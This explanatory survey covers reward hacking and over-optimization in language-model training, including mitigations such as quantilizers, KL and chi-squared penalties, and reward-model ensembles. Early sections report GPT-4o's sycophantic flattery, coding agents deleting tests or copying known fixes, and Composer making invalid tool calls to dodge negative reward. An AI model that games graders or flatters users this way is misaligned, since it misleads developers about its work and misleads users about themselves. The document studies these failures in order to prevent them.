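A much larger case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In *Lecture 9* of his course on training language models, Lambert quotes a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", which the model called "incredibly powerful". OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

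OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a preliminary explanation for the update's sycophancy. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. User ratings can favor agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

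The ratings came from real ChatGPT users, the population the model was meant to serve, so they covered the right people and the right questions. The gap looks structural, because more ratings of the same kind would have measured the same preference for agreement more precisely. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, since that person is likely to share any misconceptions in the prompt. Thumbs-up ratings do come from the people who wrote the prompts, though nobody has yet shown that this contributed to the failure.

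The checks before release had some of the same weaknesses as the reward. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback again. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' impressions were a better check than the numerical results because they were more independent of the reward.

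OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is hard to attribute the incident to any one of them. Training also moved the model's answers away from those it had given before, so some of the failure may be extremal. But the bias toward agreement probably affected less extreme answers too, since users can prefer even mild flattery.

A less harmful case shows how an error can become part of the training distribution. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. One cause was a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to favor answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

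The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only to answers with it. OpenAI thinks reusing the models' own answers as training examples reinforced the habit, and it found many creature words in the examples for its later model GPT-5.5. Each round of reuse makes such words more common in the data. A rule that keeps a model close to its training data would then help preserve the error, because that data now includes answers with goblins.

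### Graders that models exploit during training

In programming, developers can often replace a learned reward model with tests that run the code. These tests give an exact result for what they check, but passing them is still a proxy for solving the problem. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers usually build training environments from public code repositories. They find a bug that someone has already fixed, restore the repository to its state before the fix, and reward the model if its version passes hidden tests. Known ways to earn this reward without solving the problem include changing or deleting the tests, writing code that handles only the tested inputs, and making the program exit early with a signal that it succeeded.

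The paper focuses on a mistake in building the environment. If developers copy the whole repository and reset only its files, the copy may still contain the later history, including the original fix. A model can then find the fix and copy it. The tests may pass correctly, since the copied code does fix the bug. But even inside the training environment, the passed test is not evidence that the model can fix bugs by working through the code, and rewarding the model for copying does not prepare it for a bug that nobody has fixed.

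Training on real use removes the difference between a simulated environment and the real one. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, this way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' reactions into rewards and can release an updated model about every five hours. The data therefore come almost entirely from the current model working for real users, but the model still learned to exploit two flaws in its reward.

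The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. For example, if success earns +1, failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0, attempting a task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is worse than the 0 from an invalid call. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

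The second flaw was harder to spot because the behavior it produced is often desirable. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made to users' code, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A good assistant should ask when a request is unclear, but the reward never discouraged further questions. The share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

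Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will not accept a model that only appears to help, so each exploit works like a bug report. In their test, 2.28% more of an updated Composer's edits remained in users' code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, which supports the view that the method is useful overall. But users will catch an exploit this way only if they dislike the result. A programmer will soon complain about an assistant that keeps asking questions, whereas many ChatGPT users gave good ratings to answers that flattered them.

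## Does limiting the distance from the base distribution prevent extremal failure?

If one in 1,000 of a model's ordinary answers is badly overrated, those answers do little harm until an optimizer starts choosing them often. Excluding unfamiliar answers does not prevent this, because the overrated ones are familiar. Several proposals therefore limit how much more often an optimizer may produce an outcome than the base distribution does.

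### Choosing at random from the top fraction

In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a kind of agent called a quantilizer. It makes a decision in four steps:

1. Start from a base distribution Q over actions, for example one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it.
2. Rank the actions by their proxy value U.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together have probability q under Q.
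4. Pick one of these at random, with the same relative probabilities as in Q.

With q = 1, a quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that the base distribution can produce. A basketball scout with q = 0.1 would pick at random from the tallest tenth of the usual candidates. If one candidate in 100,000 had Robert Wadlow's condition, about one in 10,000 of the scout's signings would be such a player. A scout who always took the tallest candidate would sign such a player whenever one was available.

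Each action that the quantilizer keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action drops to zero. This limits the average harm in the same way that coverage limits the average error. Let H be the harm an action does that the proxy leaves out, and suppose H is never negative. Then

average H under P ≤ (average H under Q)/q.

Choosing from the top 10% therefore causes at most 10 times the expected harm of choosing from the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. Limiting harm this way doesn't require knowing which actions are harmful, only that choosing from the base distribution causes little harm on average.

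Suppose the proxy is normally distributed under Q with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is never lower than an action's true value, and exceeds it by 0.1 on average.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average proxy U | Largest possible average error | Guaranteed goal V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10 | −7.3 |

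The guarantee is best at about the top fifth. Beyond that, the possible harm grows faster than the proxy.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee of this kind. If a strategy makes some action 50 times as likely as in the base distribution, all of the hidden harm might lie in that action, so expected harm could be 50 times the base level. To keep the factor at 10, no action may become more than 10 times as likely. A quantilizer gets the most proxy value within that limit by raising the best actions to 10 times their base probability and dropping the rest. According to the forum post *when to use quantilization*, subtracting a penalty for unusual actions and then taking the single best action does not work as well. An agent that always takes the same one-in-a-million action makes it a million times as likely, whatever the penalty.

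MIRI sees a further advantage of quantilizers over agents that accept any action above a fixed standard. Such an agent might build a maximizer to act for it, since that would meet the standard. A quantilizer would rarely do so if building a maximizer is improbable under Q.

### What the guarantee assumes

The base distribution has to be safe enough that 1/q times its harm is tolerable. If a person's ordinary actions cause a disaster once in a million decisions, choosing from the top thousandth of those actions could cause one once in a thousand.

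The proof also requires that H is never negative, so the proxy may overrate actions but not underrate them. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops this assumption. Suppose the proxy overrates a tenth of all actions by 90 points and underrates the rest by 10, so its average error is zero. If the overrated actions are also the top tenth, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an average error of 90. Carey proves that if the proxy can underrate actions by any amount, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. If there is also a limit on how far the proxy can overrate actions, the best guarantee comes from either exact imitation or pure maximization.

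This matters most for actions with large and remote consequences. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. Good and bad effects may roughly cancel in the base distribution, but a quantilizer could keep the bad effects without the good ones that offset them.

Repeated decisions weaken the limit as well. An agent that chooses two actions, each from the top eighth, can make a particular pair 8 × 8 = 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. A language model that chose each of 500 tokens from the top half could make a particular answer up to 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely. Treating the whole sequence as one action restores the limit of 1/q, but the agent must then compare whole sequences instead of single steps.

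Finally, the base distribution must not change in response to the selection. A reply in the discussion of *when to use quantilization* gives the example of picking a teacher at random from those whose students' test scores pass a threshold. This works best if only a fixed amount of the measured performance is fake. If all the teachers learn to exploit the test, the guarantee no longer applies.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using records of human play as the base distribution:

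- **Mountain Car.** The goal was to drive a car out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewarded its distance to the right.
- **Hopper.** The goal was for a one-legged robot to stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward.
- **Video Pinball.** The proxy was the game's score, and the goal subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

Reinforcement learning on the proxy alone exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. On Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation, but those with a larger q did about as well as imitation. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

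The theoretical guarantee applied only to Pinball, so the theory did not predict where the method would help. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the best recorded games, and the theorem does not account for errors in that copying. The top 1% of the 3,835 Hopper games is only about 38 games. The experiment supports quantilizing over unrestricted optimization, but it is weak evidence that quantilizers outperform the people they copy.

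### The KL penalty and heavy tails

Developers who train language models with a reward model commonly limit the distance in a softer way. Instead of forbidding large increases in probability, they maximize

(average U under P) − λ · KL(P, Q),

where Q is the initial model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best P multiplies the base probability of each answer by e^(U/λ) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If U has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, this raises its average by 1/λ. With λ = 0.5, the average proxy rises by 2, for a KL divergence of 2.

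Limiting the distance is reasonably safe under favorable conditions. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the average V grows without limit as λ shrinks to zero. If the proxy has a heavy tail, however, there is no best P, because e^(U/λ) grows faster than the base probabilities shrink, which makes the sum infinite. They prove that for any heavy-tailed proxy with a finite mean, a distribution can have as high an average proxy and as small a KL divergence from the base as one likes.

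Suppose P(U > t) = 1/t² for t ≥ 1. Under the base distribution, the proxy exceeds 10,000 with probability 10⁻⁸. Raise this probability to 10⁻³ by making each such answer 100,000 times as likely, and scale down all other answers slightly. Since each of the favored answers scores at least 10,000, they add at least 10⁻³ × 10,000 = 10 to the average proxy. (They actually average 20,000, so the rise is nearly 20.) The KL divergence is

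0.001 · log(100,000) + 0.999 · log 0.999 ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.01.

A higher threshold gives the same gain for even less:

| Threshold t | Base probability of U > t | New probability | Added to average U | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | at least 10 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | at least 10 | 0.00015 |
| 100 million | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | at least 10 | 0.000002 |

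At the lowest of these thresholds, 99.9% of answers come from the same distribution as before, apart from the tiny share of extreme ones. If the extreme scores are errors, the model has gained nothing of value, and a developer watching the KL divergence would see almost no change. Kwa and colleagues also prove that a light-tailed quantity cannot change much when the KL divergence is small, so a light-tailed V cannot rise much here, however high the proxy goes.

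The argument also applies to language models because a model generates text one token at a time and the reward model scores only the finished text. Training can in principle produce any distribution over texts, including the ones in the table, by adjusting the token probabilities.

It is less clear whether training would find such a distribution. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed λ, the proxy and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow, which could still improve V. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. In their informal model, an AI system can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme the exploits are. Once the average proxy value is very high, almost all of it comes from exploits. The system can then make its exploits more extreme and stay within the KL limit by giving up quality, which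 reduces the proxy value only slightly.

The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested would not reward this strategy. If Llama 2 gave the best token sequence they found in 1% of its answers, its KL divergence from its usual behavior would be about 13, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. Developers can also rule out the failure by capping the reward, which is harmless for some tasks but not all. Financial returns have heavy tails, for example, so a trading system with a capped reward could receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

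### Chi-squared divergence

A KL limit can allow extremal failure even when the proxy is bounded. The overrated answers from the earlier example make up one in 1,000 of the model's usual output. Choosing from the top tenth has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, and makes no answer more than 10 times as likely, so the overrated answers would make up at most 1% of the output. But an optimizer limited only to a KL divergence of 2.3 could raise their share to 43%.

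The chi-squared divergence restricts this more. It is

χ² = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1,

which is the average of the probability ratio P/Q over outcomes drawn from P, minus 1. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio. Making an outcome 100,000 times as likely contributes its new probability times 11.5 to the KL divergence, but its new probability times 100,000 to the chi-squared divergence. For a quantilizer, χ² = 1/q − 1, which is 9 for the top tenth.

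All three limits in the next table allow choosing from the top tenth, but they differ greatly in the worst outcome they permit.

| Limit | Largest possible share of overrated answers |
|---|---|
| No answer more than 10 times as likely | 1% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 9 | 10% |
| KL divergence of at most 2.3 | 43% |

The figure for chi-squared comes from a general rule. If a quantity has standard deviation σ under the base distribution Q, changing the distribution from Q to P can move its average by at most σ · √χ². This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. An indicator that is 1 for overrated answers and 0 for others has a standard deviation of about 0.032, so when χ² is 9, the share of overrated answers can rise by at most 0.032 · √9, or about 9.5 percentage points.

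In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100 at every threshold in the table, while the KL divergence falls toward zero. A chi-squared penalty would therefore prevent that exploit, but not every exploit of that proxy. A tail of 1/t² has an infinite σ, so a change spread over many thresholds could still raise the average without limit. With a slightly lighter tail of 1/t³, σ is about 0.87, and raising the average by 10 takes a chi-squared divergence of at least 130. A KL penalty would still fail with this tail, because it is also heavy.

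### A guarantee from correlation alone

The bounds so far require some knowledge of the proxy's average error. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead assume that proxy and goal are correlated in ordinary cases, which designers are more likely to believe. They call U a correlated proxy if its correlation ρ with V is positive over the situations and actions that occur under a base policy. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for U achieves less V than the base policy.

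One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is short journeys for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. When humans drive, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But self-driving cars that optimize average speed learn to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. Older definitions handle such cases badly. Some limit how far the proxy may differ from the goal in any situation, but the two can differ enormously when a ramp is blocked.

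Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the change in V when an optimizer moves from the base distribution Q to P:

(rise in V)/σ_V ≥ (1/ρ) · [(rise in U)/σ_U − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

Here σ_U and σ_V are the standard deviations of proxy and goal under Q. The proof starts by rescaling both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under Q, which gives u and v. The difference u − ρv has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ² under Q. By the rule in the previous subsection, moving from Q to P changes its average by at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²). The average of u under P therefore exceeds ρ times the average of v by at most this amount, and rearranging gives the theorem.

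Suppose U is normal under Q, ρ = 0.9, and the optimizer chooses from the top fraction. In units of standard deviations:

| Fraction kept | χ² | Rise in U | Guaranteed change in V | Change in V if both are normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 1/5 | 4 | 1.40 | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| 1/10 | 9 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 2.67 | −1.86 | 2.40 |

For the top tenth, the goal V must rise by at least about 0.5 standard deviations, a third of what the normal model predicts. For the top hundredth, the theorem allows V to fall. With ρ = 0.5, it allows a fall of 1.7 standard deviations even for the top tenth. The theorem guarantees an improvement for the top tenth only if ρ is above about 0.81, which is high for a proxy of something as hard to measure as helpfulness.

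In principle, a designer could avoid reward hacking by maximizing the right-hand side of the inequality. If the maximum is above zero, V has risen, and if not, the designer can keep the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any ρ between 0 and 1, it can be impossible to raise the right-hand side above zero even when another policy would improve both proxy and goal. A designer who relies on the guarantee may then keep the base policy and miss that improvement.

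### Actions and their consequences

Laidlaw and colleagues describe a KL penalty on the model's responses as current practice in training language models on human preferences. They recommend replacing KL with chi-squared divergence and comparing the two policies' occupancy measures, rather than their actions in each situation as the usual penalty does. An occupancy measure describes how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less.

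Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of insulin treatment illustrates the difference. The proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin, while the goal is the patient's health. If a policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, its actions stay close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the occupancy measure counts this drift directly. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response, but can differ for an agent that takes many steps, such as Cursor's coding model. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a general guarantee like the one in their theorem.

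Occupancy measures are hard to calculate, so they train a second network to distinguish the new policy's situations and actions from the base policy's. Its output estimates the log of the probability ratio, which they use to compute the penalty. They tested this method, called ORPO, on the traffic and insulin simulators and three other tasks. In a simulated pandemic, the proxy for choosing lockdown levels left out political costs. In a small grid world, a robot could make all its tomatoes appear watered by standing in a sprinkler. In the language-model task, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one represented the true goal.

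The table gives the median V over five runs at each method's best penalty strength. For the occupancy penalties, it shows the better of two versions, one that compares situations only and one that also compares actions.

| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
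| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −10.24 | −48.9 | same as on actions | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |
| Trained on the goal itself | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended far below the base policy. Penalties on actions prevented this in every task, but they barely improved on the base policy in the pandemic and insulin tasks. Occupancy penalties improved on it, and the chi-squared version achieved about 85% of the possible gain in the traffic and insulin tasks. In the pandemic task, the best penalty achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain.

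The evidence for using occupancy measures is stronger than the evidence for using chi-squared. KL did slightly better than chi-squared in the pandemic task, and in the language-model task they differed by only 0.13, less than the variation between KL runs. Chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of penalty strengths, which matters because a developer cannot observe V to pick the best strength. The researchers could observe V, so their results are probably better than a developer would get. They also did not train the language model on the reward model that stood in for the goal, because they found that enough optimization could exploit that reward model too.

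Audrey Huang and others also proposed chi-squared divergence for language models in 2024. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, resembles direct preference optimization and learns from a fixed set of preference data, according to Laidlaw and colleagues. The work is mainly theoretical, so it adds more to the argument for chi-squared divergence than to the experimental evidence.

### Preparing for the worst goal

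Many different goals have the same correlation with a given proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under whichever of these goals is worst for it. They calculate the worst goal exactly. With u again denoting the rescaled proxy, and ū its average under P, the smallest possible rise in V, in standard deviations, is

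ρ · ū − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − ū²).

For the top tenth and ρ = 0.9, this gives 0.52, compared with 0.50 from the earlier theorem. The improvement is small, but the correlation alone can't guarantee more, because some goal with that correlation gives exactly this value. In this example, that goal rises steadily with the proxy except for a sudden drop of 1.8 standard deviations at the boundary of the top tenth, which resembles a change of regime at the point where the optimizer starts choosing.

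The formula also implies that one way to optimize is completely safe. If the ratio P/Q increases linearly with the proxy, χ² equals ū² and the second term vanishes. V then rises by ρ · ū, whatever the shape of the relation between proxy and goal. However, this method can raise the average proxy score only slightly, because probabilities can't be negative. If the lowest score in the base distribution is 3 standard deviations below average, the average can rise by at most a third of a standard deviation. An agent may also be unable to reweight outcomes this way, since it does not control every situation it meets.

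The correlated goals considered in the worst case may include absurd ones, so Liu and colleagues also tried a version that considers only goals made up of known features, such as journey time and acceleration, with unknown weights. This version shows designers which feature would do the most damage if they had weighted it wrongly.

Liu and colleagues compared both versions with ORPO on the same five kinds of task, with five runs of each method. The general version had the best results under the worst-case correlated goal, and the version with known features did best under the worst-case goal made up of those features. Both were competitive with ORPO on the actual goals. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, Liu and colleagues also sampled 1,000 possible goals at each of several correlations. The general version had the highest average result and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

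The worst-case results are partly to be expected because the new methods train on much the same quantity that the test measures, so the test with randomly drawn goals is more informative. The methods also need a value for ρ, which designers rarely know. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

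None of these guarantees covers outcomes that the base distribution never produces. The correlation ρ is an average over the base distribution, which gives these outcomes zero weight, so V could take any value on them without changing ρ. Both theorems therefore require that any outcome with zero probability under Q also has zero probability under P.

Very rare outcomes are almost as poorly constrained. If an outcome has probability p under Q, its V can be up to about σ_V/√p below average, which is 1,000 standard deviations for a one-in-a-million outcome. An optimizer that produced this outcome 1% of the time could lower the average V by 10 standard deviations. The theorem's bound covers this case, since χ² would be about 100, but only if the values used for σ_V and ρ take the rare outcome into account. Designers who estimate them from 10,000 samples from Q have about a 1% chance of seeing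 it.

Liu and colleagues found that ORPO policies still visited situations and actions that the base policy never produced, although the penalty for doing so should in theory be infinite. This happened because the network that estimates the probability ratio had been trained too little to detect them. Training it more greatly reduced such visits and improved the worst-case results. But the theoretical upper bound on its error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the network detected no cases outside the base distribution, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed some.

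## Can an optimizer be made to avoid options it knows little about?

A limit on distance from the base distribution treats all rare outcomes alike, including a rare answer that experts have checked many times. Pessimism depends instead on how much the optimizer knows about each option. It ranks options by a cautious lower estimate,

L = U − z · s,

where s is the standard error of the proxy for that option and z sets the degree of caution. Statisticians call L a lower confidence bound.

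### How large should the margin be?

Particle physicists who search thousands of energies for signs of a new particle will probably find an impressive bump somewhere by chance. They call this the look-elsewhere effect, so they demand stronger evidence than if they had looked at only one energy. An optimizer that compares many noisy estimates has the same problem, so z should grow with the number of options n.

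If the errors are independent and normal, a natural choice for z is the number of standard deviations that one error in n exceeds, which is about 2 for 40 options. A forum post that applies the correction to Goodhart's law recommends 5 for 200,000 options, but the same calculation gives 4.4. The chance that any of 200,000 errors exceeds 5 standard deviations is about 6%.

Suppose the team that funds programmes has a familiar candidate, with an estimated quality of 2.0 and a standard error of 0.3 after several trials. It also has an unfamiliar one, with an estimate of 3.5 and a standard error of 1 after a single small trial. Which one has the higher lower estimate depends on how many programmes the team compared:

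| Options compared (n) | z | L, familiar programme | L, unfamiliar programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 200,000 | 4.4 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

A result of 3.5 is unlikely to be mostly luck when there are few competitors, but among a thousand, some programme was bound to get a very lucky trial, so the familiar one is the safer choice. Bayesian shrinkage doesn't depend on n, because its prior already accounts for how rare good programmes are. The margin is useful to someone without a prior they trust.

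Only options with a real chance of winning should count toward n. The team can estimate n by drawing error bars of z standard errors, counting the options whose bars overlap the leader's, recomputing z for that smaller number, and repeating. Errors that options share, such as those from a fitted line, also reduce n.

At the other extreme, an optimizer might choose among all possible arrangements of the atoms in a room. Since z grows roughly like √(2 log n), and log n is at least comparable to the number of atoms, z would reach tens of trillions or more if the errors were independent. The optimizer would then accept only options with practically no uncertainty.

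### What the margin protects against

Suppose the margins m are wide enough that every option's true value lies within m of its estimate. Let a be the option with the highest lower estimate and b the one that is truly best. Then

V(a) ≥ L(a) ≥ L(b) = U(b) − m(b) ≥ V(b) − 2m(b).

The loss depends only on how accurately the optimizer estimates the value of the best option. An optimizer that picks the highest U can lose up to m(a) + m(b), and m(a) may be very large, because picking this way favors options with large errors.

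Pessimism therefore addresses the regressional effect directly, but it improves the choice only when some options are more uncertain than others. The thousand programmes in the original example all had the same standard error, so a pessimistic team would still fund the one with the highest estimate. The team would expect a quality of at least 4.6 − 3.1 = 1.5, below the 2.3 that the winner delivers on average.

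Whether pessimism prevents extremal failure depends on the model that supplies the standard errors. In the sugar example, suppose someone fits a straight line to 100 observations spread evenly between 0 and 2 units, with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. At 20 units the line predicts a benefit of 18, with a standard error of 0.66. Subtracting two standard errors leaves 16.7, although the true benefit is zero. Each further unit adds 0.9 to the estimate and only 0.07 to the amount subtracted, so a pessimistic optimizer would still choose as much sugar as it could get.

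Now suppose the same person fits a curve with an s² term. The observations contain little information about the curvature, so the standard error at 20 units is about 24. If the fitted curve happens to match the true one, the lower estimate peaks at about 3.5 units, where the benefit is 2.9. The best choice within the data is worth 1.8, so maximizing the lower estimate leads to a choice slightly outside the data, with a larger benefit. Both cases used the same observations and the same z, but only the second model allowed for a bend in the trend.

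### Learning and designing from fixed data

Reinforcement learning researchers developed pessimism for systems that learn from existing records and cannot run experiments. Suppose the records show that doctors gave a drug only three times, always with good results. A system that could experiment should try the drug a few more times to see whether the results were luck, but a system limited to the records cannot check, so it should be cautious. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) studies pessimism theoretically, and much of the later work on language models cites it.

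*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar idea to the design of proteins, robot bodies and superconducting materials, where testing each candidate is expensive. The usual approach is to train a network on past designs and then adjust a design step by step to raise its predicted performance. This tends to produce a design that the network wrongly predicts will perform well.

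Their method runs the same search during training. From recorded designs, it takes 50 steps in the direction that raises the network's prediction, then lowers the predictions for the designs it reaches. It also raises the predictions for recorded designs, so that predictions don't become too low everywhere, and keeps training the network to fit the recorded results. The final search starts from the best recorded design and also takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region where training has made the predictions conservative.

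The method developed by Trabucco and colleagues requires no explicit estimate of uncertainty. It gave the best results on four of seven tasks and outperformed the best earlier method by a factor of 1.16 overall. They prove, under several assumptions, that the method's network does not overestimate unfamiliar designs near the data, but the proof does not extend to designs far from the data.

### Ensembles of reward models

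For language models, a common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table applies these rules to three invented answers, of which only the first is good.

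| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Overrated by some | −0.4, 0.4, 1.6, 2.4, 3.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.62 |
| Overrated by all | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

The two cautious rules rank the good answer above the one that only some models overrate. But all three rules give the top rank to the answer that every model overrates.

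Coste and colleagues used the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. With proxies of 44 million parameters and n up to 12,500, the ensembles' final scores were up to about 30% higher than the average single proxy's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimization, but the cautious rules did not.

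Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly reduced quality.

The three rules are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from a single formula,

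−λ · log(average of e^(−U/λ)),

where the average runs over the reward models and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. A very large λ gives the mean, and a λ close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ. This gives developers a default size for the variance penalty, but only if the variance reflects the real uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues calculate that an estimate of the variance from five models has a typical error of 71%.

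Other recent methods apply the same principle. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses no separate reward model and takes the worst case over the rewards implied by several trained language models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses best-of-n to select the response with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. The bound is calculated from the sampling error in the reward model's parameters, so it covers estimation noise but not the structural gap.

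### Why agreement can give false comfort

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how an ensemble's diversity affects how well it works. They pretrained five language models in each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each language model. On ordinary comparisons, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate. But on the summarization and dialogue tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

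In the summarization task, summaries chosen by best-of-n with one of the largest of these reward models beat the initial model's summaries 85.3% of the time, as scored by a still larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five reward models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90%. Cautious rules for combining the scores added little here, since the plain mean usually did about as well as any other rule and taking the lowest score generally did worse.

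Even the most diverse ensembles rewarded some of the same flaws. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but reinforcement learning against an ensemble raised the share to about half. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well in borderline cases, but that far from the data all the members may continue the same mistaken trend.

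Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement cannot reveal such mistakes. Suppose the error of each of J reward models is the sum of a shared part and an independent part of its own. Then

variance of the average error = Var(shared) + Var(own)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(own) · (J − 1)/J.

The shared part doesn't appear in the second equation. If every model overrates confident answers by 2 points, the scores are the same as they would be if confident answers really were 2 points better. No analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases, so the scores have to be compared with outside evidence, such as the known solution to a mathematics problem.

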